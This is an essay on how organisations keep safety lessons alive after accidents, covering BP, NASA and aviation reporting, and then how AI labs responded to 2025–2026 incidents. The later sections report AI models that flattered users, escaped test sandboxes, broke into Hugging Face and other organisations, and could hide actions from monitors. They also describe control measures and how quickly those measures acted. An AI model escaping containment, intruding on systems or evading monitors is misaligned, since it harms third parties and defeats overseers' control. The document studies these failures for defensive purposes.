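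BP's internal checks had been weak. A Department of Energy (2007) summary of the Baker panel's findings describes auditors who looked mainly at legal compliance and a company that did not track safety problems through to a fix. Managers merged the refineries' figures before passing them up, so executives often didn't see which site had which problem. Extracts from the panel's report in Brazier (2007) add that repeated audits found the same problems. Counting repeat findings is an easy way to test a company's tracking, because a problem that reappears was either never fixed or fixed badly.

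A long list of actions can itself make safety work harder. The Baker panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, found that head office had overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives.

The panel also recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board for five years, according to Fox News' *Report cites unsafe conditions at BP refineries before deadly Texas City explosion*. Five years from the panel's January 2007 report would have ended six months before the regulator confirmed the last corrections. A monitor should therefore serve until the work is finished, with no fixed end date.

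Outside reviewers also make mistakes. In 2009 the regulator cited BP for 439 new violations, then withdrew 110 after BP produced documents showing, for example, that some of the equipment was out of service. A tracking system needs a way to close items as mistaken and should count them separately from completed work.

A company can carry out an investigation's recommendation without becoming any safer. *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?* (Kletz, 2008) describes a factory where a valve failed to close and a drum overflowed onto a worker. The investigators proposed testing the valve every two weeks, but the factory filled 700 drums a week, and each filling already tested the valve. Someone who checked only whether the new tests had started would have marked the recommendation complete. It is better to check whether the change would have prevented the accident.

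### Writing down the reason

Once a safeguard is in place, the main danger is that a sensible person removes it. Gardener and Bainbridge (2006), in *Corporate Memory Loss*, warn that later managers may save money by removing equipment added after an accident, unless somebody remembers what it is for. Crawley (2008), in *Lessons Learned Equals Improved Safety Culture*, describes the same problem with engineering standards, which people skip when they can't see the point of them.

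One of Kletz's examples is a restriction plate, a metal plate with a small hole that limits the flow into a vessel. Engineers choose the size of the vessel's relief valve assuming the plate is there. If a fitter removes the plate, the plant runs normally, perhaps for years, until the pressure rises and the valve is too small to relieve it. Kletz notes that a length of narrow pipe also limits the flow, and that people are less likely to remove it.

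When a safeguard is easy to remove, the reason for it belongs in the document someone would have to open to change the safeguard. An entry might read "Restriction plate, 20 mm. The relief valve is sized for this flow. Recalculate the valve size before removing the plate," rather than just "Restriction plate, 20 mm." The explanation takes a minute to write while the investigators are still around, but may be impossible to reconstruct ten years later.

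Writing down the reason for a safety rule helps only if someone who reads it reviews later changes. In 1966 a liquefied petroleum gas fire at Feyzin, France, killed 18 people. One company responded by writing standards for handling the gas, publicising them, inspecting its equipment and spending £30,000 on improvements at a single plant. Somebody later fitted a brass valve meant for domestic heating to a gas pipeline at that plant, and it leaked. The people who installed, approved and used the valve all failed to notice anything wrong. The job was too cheap to need financial approval, so the only paperwork was probably a workshop slip or a work permit.

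Many plants now require experienced engineers to review every modification, however small, a practice called management of change. *Stories to keep us safe* (Macleod, 2020) gives an example of what happens without it. A supplier couldn't provide the specified mesh for holding catalyst pellets in a reactor, so an engineer accepted a slightly coarser one after checking it against the size of the pellets. He missed the important reason for the specified size, which was that the pellets shrink in use. They slipped through the coarser mesh and broke up, and the shutdowns cost millions of dollars.

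Written procedures need the same treatment and more upkeep. Gardener and Bainbridge quote Kletz's warning that procedures corrode faster than steel. They add that specialists often write safety cases for the regulator, and the operators who need the information never see it.

### Lessons nobody looks up

Many organisations put their lessons in a searchable database. NASA has had one online since 1994. In a 2001 survey by Congress's audit office, only 23% of the agency's managers said they had ever entered a lesson, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). For its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), the NASA Office of Inspector General asked the managers of 28 recent missions about the database. Sixteen had used it and six had found it useful. One manager had found nothing helpful, "but we were able to say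 that we had checked this box". Twelve had contributed to it, and only ten knew that they were required to.

NASA issued a new procedure for collecting lessons in March 2005, two years after the Columbia accident. The auditors counted 73 lessons entered that year by centres other than the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and 10 in 2006. The yearly count stayed at about that level until 2010, when the Kennedy Space Center added 78 lessons from the Shuttle programme. The laboratory entered between 10 and 15 every year, probably because it had its own internal process that applied to all its projects. Money doesn't explain the difference between centres, because over three years the laboratory received $70,000 and entered 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000, some of it for other work, and entered 5.

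NASA also weakened its rule on recording lessons. Until 2007 managers had to submit them throughout a project, but after that only at the end, when the people who had learned the early lessons might have left. In 2009 two senior officials wrote to every centre urging staff to record lessons while memories were fresh, but the chief engineer later conceded that the letter had made no measurable difference.

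Even with a full database, people would search only when they suspected there was something to find. For example, Kletz explained in a 1971 newsletter that a small ball valve stops the leak when a glass level gauge breaks, provided the operators have fully opened the isolation valve. In July 2007 an American safety bulletin described a fire made worse by a broken gauge, but its recommendations didn't mention ball valves.

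Engineers consult design standards because their work requires it, so a lesson reaches more people when it is written into one. At six of NASA's ten centres, staff did not cross-reference lessons to their engineering standards. A company with a lessons database should keep each entry open until somebody has changed a standard or signed a decision not to. The share of lessons that changed a standard is a much more useful measure than the number of entries in the database.

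The newsletters were better read than most databases. Kletz started with about 30 readers at ICI in 1968 and had about 2,500, inside and outside the company, by the mid-1970s. He retired in 1982. His successor kept the newsletter going for 18 months, then retired early, and ICI dropped it.

### Reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they were allowed to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but had no system for warning other airlines.

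The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA still runs the scheme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It removes names before anyone else sees a report, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish people. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

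Kletz offered a simpler version of the same protection. Other companies sent him accounts of their embarrassing near misses because he never said where they had happened. But such arrangements are fragile. Crawley recalls that the newsletters suffered after somebody sued a company for not reporting an incident that had appeared in them.

Fear is the usual reason employees don't report problems. Gardener and Bainbridge point out that targets for reducing incidents give people a reason not to report them, and the Baker panel thought BP's refineries were probably under-reporting near misses. Supervisors may also fail to recognise a near miss. To copy the aviation scheme, a company needs someone outside the reporter's chain of command to receive the reports, and a written promise about what managers will not do with them.

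A reporting scheme needs a set number of reports that triggers action, and someone named in advance who must respond. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Accident investigators then searched existing safety data and found 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about two a month, when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The data had been available before the collision, but nobody was required to act when the count reached a given level.

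### Retelling the accident

Staff who weren't there for an accident need to hear what happened, and some consultants sell dramatic ways of telling them. Larkin (2019), in *Corporate Memory of Accidents Lasts Only Three Years*, says that people remember illustrated accident reports up to eight times longer than plain text. The evidence is a laboratory test in which people sorted cards they had seen a few hours earlier and recognised pictures far more accurately than abstract words. The test measured accuracy, not how long the memories lasted, and the cards had nothing to do with accidents.

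Larkin's firm advises companies on this kind of communication. In CEP (2018), he and a safety manager at a chemical company also recommend frightening employees. They cite an experiment in which 30% of people who saw scary pictures of tetanus and got a clinic's address, map and opening hours went for an injection, compared with 3% of people who saw a frightening message without those details. Since both groups had seen a frightening message, the clinic details made the difference. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues did find a modest average benefit from fear when they pooled the results of 127 papers in 2015. The benefit was larger for things people do once than for things they must keep doing, and most safety precautions are the second kind.

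The three-year figure comes from a better study, in which Barry Throness interviewed employees about incidents in his own company's safety records. After three years almost nobody remembered an incident, except the people directly involved and those responsible for the corrective actions. This is one company's experience, and people who volunteer for corrective work may care more to begin with. Still, it suggests giving some of that work to people from other teams, so that they remember why it was needed.

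Japan Airlines has put more effort into retelling an accident than almost any other company. In August 1985 one of its jumbo jets crashed into a mountain because Boeing technicians had wrongly repaired a bulkhead seven years earlier. The crash killed 520 of the 524 people aboard. In 2006, after a series of lapses led the government to order improvements, the airline opened its Safety Promotion Center near Tokyo's Haneda airport. Employees visit as part of their training and see the torn bulkhead, crushed seats and notes that passengers wrote to their families as the plane went down.

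In January 2024 a Japan Airlines plane hit a coastguard aircraft while landing at Haneda and caught fire. All 379 people on the airliner got out. Airlines also have to train cabin crews in evacuation regularly, so this one escape can't show whether the centre made a difference, although it is often taken as proof that it did. The centre has not prevented every lapse. In 2018 a British court jailed one of the airline's co-pilots for reporting to fly while far over the alcohol limit, and the Japanese government reprimanded the company over drinking by pilots in 2024.

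### How often to drill

Emergency skills fade faster than most training timetables allow for. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of skill decay and found that after more than a year without practice, the average trainee did worse than about 92% of trainees had done straight after training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. In a 2019 trial, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned health workers to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation at different intervals for a year. By the end, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% of those who practised once a year. Many participants dropped out, and only 26 people in the monthly group finished, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

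Suppose a skill halves every six months without practice and each drill fully restores it. With yearly drills, a team facing an emergency at a random moment has on average 54% of its skill, and just before the next drill it has 25%. With drills every three months, the figures are 85% and 71%. A company can estimate the real rate of skill loss by running an unannounced drill and comparing the result with the last planned one.

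### The default test

Each of these tools can be set up to work only while someone cares, or to continue until somebody decides to stop it. The test is whether it would continue if everyone who remembers the incident left and nobody made any new decision about it. That situation is realistic, since most staff at a growing company may be newcomers within two years. The Navy's yearly Thresher training passes this test, but ICI's newsletter did not.

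Useless precautions can also continue by default, as the valve test at the drum factory could have done for decades. Recording the reason for a precaution helps here too, because a later engineer can see when the reason no longer applies.

| Tool | Works only while someone cares | Continues by default | What can still end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking recommendations | The team doing the work closes its own items | An outsider must confirm each item, with reports on fixed dates | The outsider's term expires before the work is done |
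| Recording reasons | Experienced staff explain the safeguard when asked | The reason sits beside the requirement, and every change needs a review | Jobs so small that they skip the review |
| Lessons database | Staff add and search entries if they have time | Each entry stays open until somebody changes a standard or signs a refusal | Managers relax the rule, as NASA did in 2007 |
| Near-miss reporting | Staff report to their own manager | A protected channel outside the chain of command, with a set trigger for action | One broken promise of confidentiality |
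| Retelling accidents | A newsletter, poster or anniversary speech | A required part of joining the company, with its own budget | Budget cuts, or a story that no longer resembles the work |
| Drills | Managers fit them in when work is quiet | Staff who miss one cannot do the job until they catch up | Scenarios that no longer match the hazard |

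## How AI labs and lawmakers have responded to incidents

AI labs have a much shorter record to study than mines or airlines. Two incidents from 2025 happened long enough ago that we can check what the companies kept doing afterwards. A far bigger incident in July 2026 has produced the strongest response so far, but it happened less than five months ago.

### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made it flatter people and agree with them far too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May the company explained that the results had looked good in its usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. None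 of its pre-launch tests measured flattery, which researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to add such a test and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would let some users try new versions early and announce more of its changes.

OpenAI was using the sycophancy test by August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and reported that the model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Outsiders can easily check this kind of promise, because a missing score would be obvious at the next launch. The promise to act on testers' doubts is harder to check, since the public rarely hears about launches that didn't happen. One such delay became public in late September 2026, 17 months after the flattering update, when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns its own researchers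 had raised, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

Commercial pressure returned much sooner. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so many users objected that OpenAI restored the older, more flattering model for paying customers within days, and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This fits the theory behind the drug-company study, in which competing aims regain attention as memory of an error fades. At OpenAI that took about six months, though the test stayed in place.

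### A hacking campaign that used Claude

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacking group had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. It banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and said it had improved its detection methods.

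News outlets around the world covered the report, and a House committee invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify. A different Anthropic witness appeared at the hearing on 17 December, 34 days after the report. The hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services. Congress passed no law in response, and public debate about the case largely faded.

Anthropic's own response may have lasted much longer, but outsiders have little way of knowing, because better detection of misuse produces no public number like OpenAI's sycophancy score. A lab that wants credit for continuing to apply a lesson has to publish something that people can compare from year to year.

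### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | Days since disclosure | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 0 | Disclosed that its models were responsible |
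| 7 August | 17 | Slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of its hacking ability |
| 18 August | 28 | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 26 August | 36 | Published a technical report and a plan of action |
| 1 September | 42 | Rated Astra's hacking ability Critical, its highest level, before releasing it in September |
| 20 September | 61 | Paused training again after another model reached the internet |
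| 28 September | 69 | Published draft guidelines on safety cases for training |
| 1 October | 72 | Resumed training |
| 18 November | 120 | Published an account of its safeguards from training to release |

Three days after the disclosure, as executives at other AI companies asked for details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). It published the report 33 days later. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that it should never have happened. One of its teams had seen early signs in late May, about eight weeks before the company connected the activity with Hugging Face.

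The first pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, and only on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI had never before paused any development because of safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but that neither was stopping.

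### How much of it was a response to the incident

OpenAI had two reasons to act in August, the Hugging Face attack and its model Astra, so it is hard to tell what it would have done without the attack. It told Fortune that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but eight days later its plan of action described the stricter safeguards as a response to the attack and, separately, to Astra. OpenAI would probably have slowed down for Astra even without the attack. Astra had not taken part in it, and OpenAI's published safety framework, which specifies the safeguards that different model capabilities require, already committed the company to pause development if a model reached the Critical level.

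No other lab makes a clean comparison, because all the large ones were reacting to the same news and had their own incidents to explain. Still, the content of some changes suggests what caused them. Astra was slowed mostly because of the framework. The clearer rules on who must act on a warning and who can stop a run came mostly from the incident, since ignored warnings were among its causes.

The framework also shows that a commitment made in a quiet period can still hold years later. OpenAI first published it in 2023 and slowed the release of its Astra model in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier AI lab, a company that develops the most capable models, had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risk. Anthropic had a similar commitment to pause, also written in a quiet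 period, but softened the wording in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The Hugging Face incident happened five months later.

### From eight weeks to two and a half hours

The second incident, on 20 September, was the first public test of OpenAI's new safeguards. A research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on OpenAI's November account, reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours.

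This response was much faster than the eight weeks it took for July's warning signs to lead to action, but it still looks slower than OpenAI's new rule allows. OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this alert was top priority, staff took about two hours too long.

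OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is an improvement because stopping a model no longer depends on whether each researcher's program has its own off switch. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. If most of September's delay came from people deciding what to do, a faster switch would have shortened it very little, and the better measure is the time from first alert to full stop.

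### What is still in place after four months

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since August. At first, the company required it for training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and for every use of Astra with tools. By November, it covered all use of frontier models in research and all tool use by models inside the company. This resembles how the American towns kept increasing their flood precautions for years after a flood, although OpenAI's expansion spans only four months.

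OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November account, also describes training models with no connection to the internet. The central control is set to cut off frontier models' output if the control itself fails. Both measures stay in place unless somebody decides to reverse them, so they can continue after everyone who remembers the incident has left.

Monitoring is more exposed to cuts. In August OpenAI estimated that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a large share, and researchers who want the computing power for experiments will notice it every day. NASA's managers cut the Shuttle budget for much smaller savings. A fall in OpenAI's percentage would not prove that attention had faded, though, because better monitors may need less computing power. The share of runs that OpenAI monitors and the share of planted test incidents that its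 monitors catch would be better indicators.

The public knows most of this only because OpenAI chose to publish it. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

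OpenAI's agents also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, during tests the company ran before it resumed training. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they had not released a new version, so users still had the faulty one months later.

### What the other labs disclosed

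After OpenAI's disclosure, three other large labs reported break-ins by their own models. Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during testing. A Meta model had reached the internet and hacked another company. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, which Google confirmed only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

OpenAI kept finding more cases as it reviewed its models' past activity. Its agents had used the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission in ways the company had not expected. On 18 June, one got into an Australian government portal that publishes Medicare statistics. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, made that case public and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

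Much of the apparent surge in AI hacking is an increase in reporting. Google's intrusions and the Australian one happened before the Hugging Face incident became public. They came to light because companies had started searching their records and journalists had started asking about incidents. Some of the cases also share a cause. Irregular, a startup that runs security tests for AI labs, was conducting the tests in both the Google and the Meta cases, and it attributed Meta's to a problem in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Counting the Meta and Anthropic disclosures as independent failures exaggerates how often labs lose control of their models.

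A short list of disclosed incidents may only mean that a lab has not searched its records thoroughly. Comparing labs by their number of disclosures would make OpenAI look worse for having done its review.

The labs also drew different conclusions. In August Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. All the frontier labs signed a letter, Pacing the Frontier, which suggests they agree to some extent that speed is part of the problem, but a company gives up much less by signing a letter than by stopping a training run.

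### Congress has a window and doesn't use it

Members of Congress had written letters about the incident by 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Their early proposals included an AI Kill Switch Act, described in an article on Rep. Lieu's website. The most serious effort, talks between Republican and Democratic senators, gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks.

On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, writing that the policy window was open "for now" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, some of which it had earlier declined to support. The next day, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan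 AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that a draft Senate bill would have given AI companies a duty of care. Senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also override state AI laws.

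On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same day, Roll Call reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". By 25 September, Nix (2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do, in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a bill before the elections.

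Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November, with no federal safety law for frontier AI in place. The old Congress sits until early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and supporters have to start again with the new members. OpenAI has continued to ask for action, and its later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, cites the incident as a reason for governments to set security requirements now.

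It is hard to tell from the stall whether lawmakers lost interest, because they disagreed about the substance, the president opposed them, and an election was seven weeks away when the talks were most active. In Kingdon's terms, they had an undeniable problem and several proposals but lacked favourable politics. The laws passed quickly after earlier accidents mostly built on work done beforehand, whereas the Senate negotiators were still arguing about the outline.

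It is also early, since only 137 days had passed between the disclosure and 5 December. Of the nine accident laws compared earlier, only the one after Chatsworth passed that quickly. The other eight took between five months and six years, so a law responding to the Hugging Face incident in 2027 would be about as fast as usual. For that to happen, either the window for legislation would have to stay open through a change of Congress or another incident would have to occur.

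### Kept high, or becoming normal

The dates above show what companies and senators did, but they don't measure public attention. That requires counting the same thing repeatedly, such as answers to a poll question with fixed wording or weekly searches for the same phrase. Daily views of Wikipedia articles would also work, since anyone can download them and García-Gavilanes and colleagues used them to study attention to air crashes. Estimating a rough half-life would require the views of the article on the incident, minus the views that similar articles about AI companies got over the same period.

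Without such a series, the summer can plausibly be read in two ways. Each new disclosure may have renewed public concern before it could fade, or people may have gotten used to news of AI models breaking into things, so that each disclosure mattered less than the last.

The two readings are hard to tell apart for longer than one might expect. By the end of September there had been seven major announcements in 71 days, about one every twelve days. The table assumes that each burst of interest has a half-life of ten days, which is longer than is typical after an air crash. It uses invented units, in which the first disclosure adds 100.

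| Disclosure | Total attention if each adds 100 | Total attention if each adds 30% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 144 | 114 |
| 3 | 162 | 98 |
| 4 | 171 | 77 |
| 5 | 174 | 58 |
| 6 | 176 | 42 |
| 7 | 177 | 30 |

In the right-hand column, attention after the third disclosure, more than three weeks in, is about where it started. By then each new case was adding only half as much attention as the first, even though a newspaper reader would say the story was not going away. The jump in attention after each disclosure, compared with how serious that incident was, is therefore the useful measure.

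At OpenAI, the jump in safety attention after an incident does not seem to have shrunk. September's incident was far smaller than July's. A model got limited internet access, and OpenAI contained it. OpenAI still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, nearly as long as its first pause. If it had come to accept such incidents, it would have fixed the error and continued.

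The signs elsewhere are more mixed. In the week after the Hugging Face incident, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. Yet eight weeks after the disclosure, Axios was writing about an "AI panic" in Congress. If attention had halved every ten days and nothing had renewed it, only about 2% of the first burst would have been left by then. The later disclosures most likely kept the subject alive. But the Senate talks then stalled in the same fortnight that OpenAI paused its training for the second time, and that news did not restart them. By the end of September, the summary above ABC News' timeline said the other AI companies had "jumped on the bandwagon" with worrying events of their own, which suggests that people had come to expect such stories.

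For now, the first reading fits the labs better, but there is good reason to fear that the second will fit better in time. The companies have reported no deaths or lasting damage from these incidents, and a long run of break-ins without serious consequences could give people the same false comfort that Tinsley and colleagues found after near misses. In Congress, the election calendar explains so much of what happened that neither reading has much support.

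### What a record this short can rule out

If the whole rise in safety attention at OpenAI is temporary, a half-life of one month would leave about 4% of it after four and a half months, a half-life of six months would leave 59%, and a half-life of two years would leave 88%. The growth in monitoring and the second pause make a one-month half-life very unlikely. A 12% fall is too small to distinguish from the normal variation in how a company spends its time, so nobody can yet tell a two-year half-life from a permanent change.

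The second incident shortens the usable record further because it increased attention to safety again. Only eleven weeks of data are available since 20 September, and a rise with a six-month half-life would still be at three quarters of its peak after that time. Observing three such half-lives would take until March 2028, and the wait would start again after any further incident.

Even steady results until then would be weak evidence of a lasting change, because the mines in Madsen's study showed no decline for two years.

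## What an AI lab can do after an incident

A lab can't wait years after an incident to see how quickly its concern fades. It has to decide within days what to stop, and within months how to make sure its promises are kept once the people who made them are busy with other work. The dates below count from the day somebody first suspects an incident, because early signals are easy to lose while everyone waits for a confirmed diagnosis. Most of the examples come from OpenAI, which has published a good deal about how it handled the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, including its mistakes.

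### The first week

The lab has to decide whether to stop the affected work during the investigation. Stopping costs money immediately, and many alarms turn out to be harmless. On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged models probing the research network. Responders traced this to a test of hacking ability, in which models were leaving one another messages on a software server and using it to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models had gained administrator rights on that server the day before. A week after the alert, their traffic took the server down.

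A lab can make this mistake less likely by stopping flagged runs by default. Under this rule, anyone on call can stop a run without permission, but a flagged run can continue only if someone outside the team that owns it signs off. This will cause some needless stops. If the on-call staff haven't stopped anything for months, they probably don't feel able to.

The lab also has to decide how much work to pause. After discovering the break-in, OpenAI paused every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each workload to see whether it could restart. A narrower pause interrupts less work, but it depends on the lab already understanding what happened.

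Labs also need to protect evidence in the same few days, when engineers want to rebuild whatever broke. On 5 July OpenAI's responders took the server offline and preserved its storage before bringing up a new one. An AI lab should also keep the version of the model that misbehaved, its training data and its transcripts, because labs often replace versions. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Instead of deleting a dangerous model, a lab can keep a locked copy with a named custodian, so that the model is secure but still available to those experts.

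Staff messages from the weeks before the alarm are also worth keeping because they show who knew what, though a lab's lawyers may be uneasy about it. If the finished timeline begins on the day of the alarm, the lab probably kept too few records or didn't look further back. OpenAI's timeline begins on 20 April, 92 days before it disclosed the incident.

### The first month

The lab should commission an outside inquiry while records are fresh and managers still want answers, but it can't do this for every incident. METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. METR wants companies to track all such cases and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work.

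OpenAI gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research six days on its premises. It asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week covers the attack but leaves out the decision of 27 June and the repairs of 5 and 6 July, which reveal the most about how the company works. OpenAI said it was reviewing its response processes separately.

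A commenter on LessWrong, where the investigators' report also appeared, objected that the inquiry shouldn't be called independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse future access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in the version on beSpacific, already answers part of this by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases it points out. According to Platformer, no rule required OpenAI to make this much public. The limit on the dates covered is a more serious weakness, because readers can see marked redactions but can't judge events that nobody examined.

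A lab that wants a better inquiry can let the investigators choose what period to examine, agree on a publication date before they start, and let them list every request the lab refused. The lab then gives up some control over its secrets and may have to publish embarrassing findings. An inquiry has probably failed if every recommendation is technical.

By the end of the month, the lab needs one list of what it has promised, with an owner, a test, and an end condition for each entry. The owner should be a post rather than a person, because a commitment that belongs to a departing manager may lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems was due to leave at the end of July, and counted him as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years.

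A good way to test a safety measure is to check whether it would have prevented the incident. OpenAI calculated that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the original evaluation, in which a model can attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, tried to do so in 56% of these tests when run without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. A lab can run such a test on every new model, whereas the monitoring calculation covers only the July incident.

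### Restarting paused work

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, after removing the shared password the models were using and blocking the route they had taken. This first repair seemed to work, since three attempts to get out on 6 July had failed. But by 00:06 UTC on 8 July the models were on the internet again, and they went on to exploit another unknown flaw in the same software. OpenAI had closed one route without asking why the models were looking for routes. One reason was that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the models discussed on their message board.

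A lab can restart work on a set date or once a condition is met. A date is easier to plan around, and rivals and investors like it, but it arrives whether or not anything has been fixed. A condition is safer, provided somebody writes it down before the pressure to restart builds and someone outside the team waiting to restart confirms that it has been met. OpenAI used both approaches. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, but kept its largest run on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It moved safety research into the new environments before other work.

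OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case. Staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

The conditions should include a new attempt to break out, made by people or models that have not seen the repair. If the conditions cover only the route used last time, the lab is likely to repeat what happened on 7 July.

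### The first quarter

Over the next two months, the lab should change as many of its promises as it can so that they continue unless somebody decides to stop them. The table shows whether each of OpenAI's main commitments would continue if nobody thought about it for a year while staff changed and new models replaced old ones. These verdicts are judgments based on what OpenAI has published.

| Commitment | State when last described | After a year of neglect | Most likely way to lose it |
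|---|---|---|---|
| Training without an internet connection | In force by November | Survives | Exceptions, granted one at a time |
| Automatic stop if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet | In force by November | Survives | False alarms lead staff to loosen it |
| Monitoring of tool use by models at Sol's level or above | In force, since widened | Monitors run, but alerts go unread | Computing cost, too few reviewers |
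| Extra monitoring for Astra | In force in August, since widened | August version ends with Astra | A successor with another name |
| Round-the-clock alerts and a 30-minute limit | In force | Weakens | Tired staff, repeated false alarms |
| Test of whether models attack surrounding systems | Used on Astra | Survives if every launch reports it | Models learn to recognise it |
| Rules on who can pause what | Still in development in August | Probably fades | Nobody finishes or rehearses them |
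| Safety case, dissent report and veto before training | Being introduced in September | Survives as paperwork | Copying from the last one |
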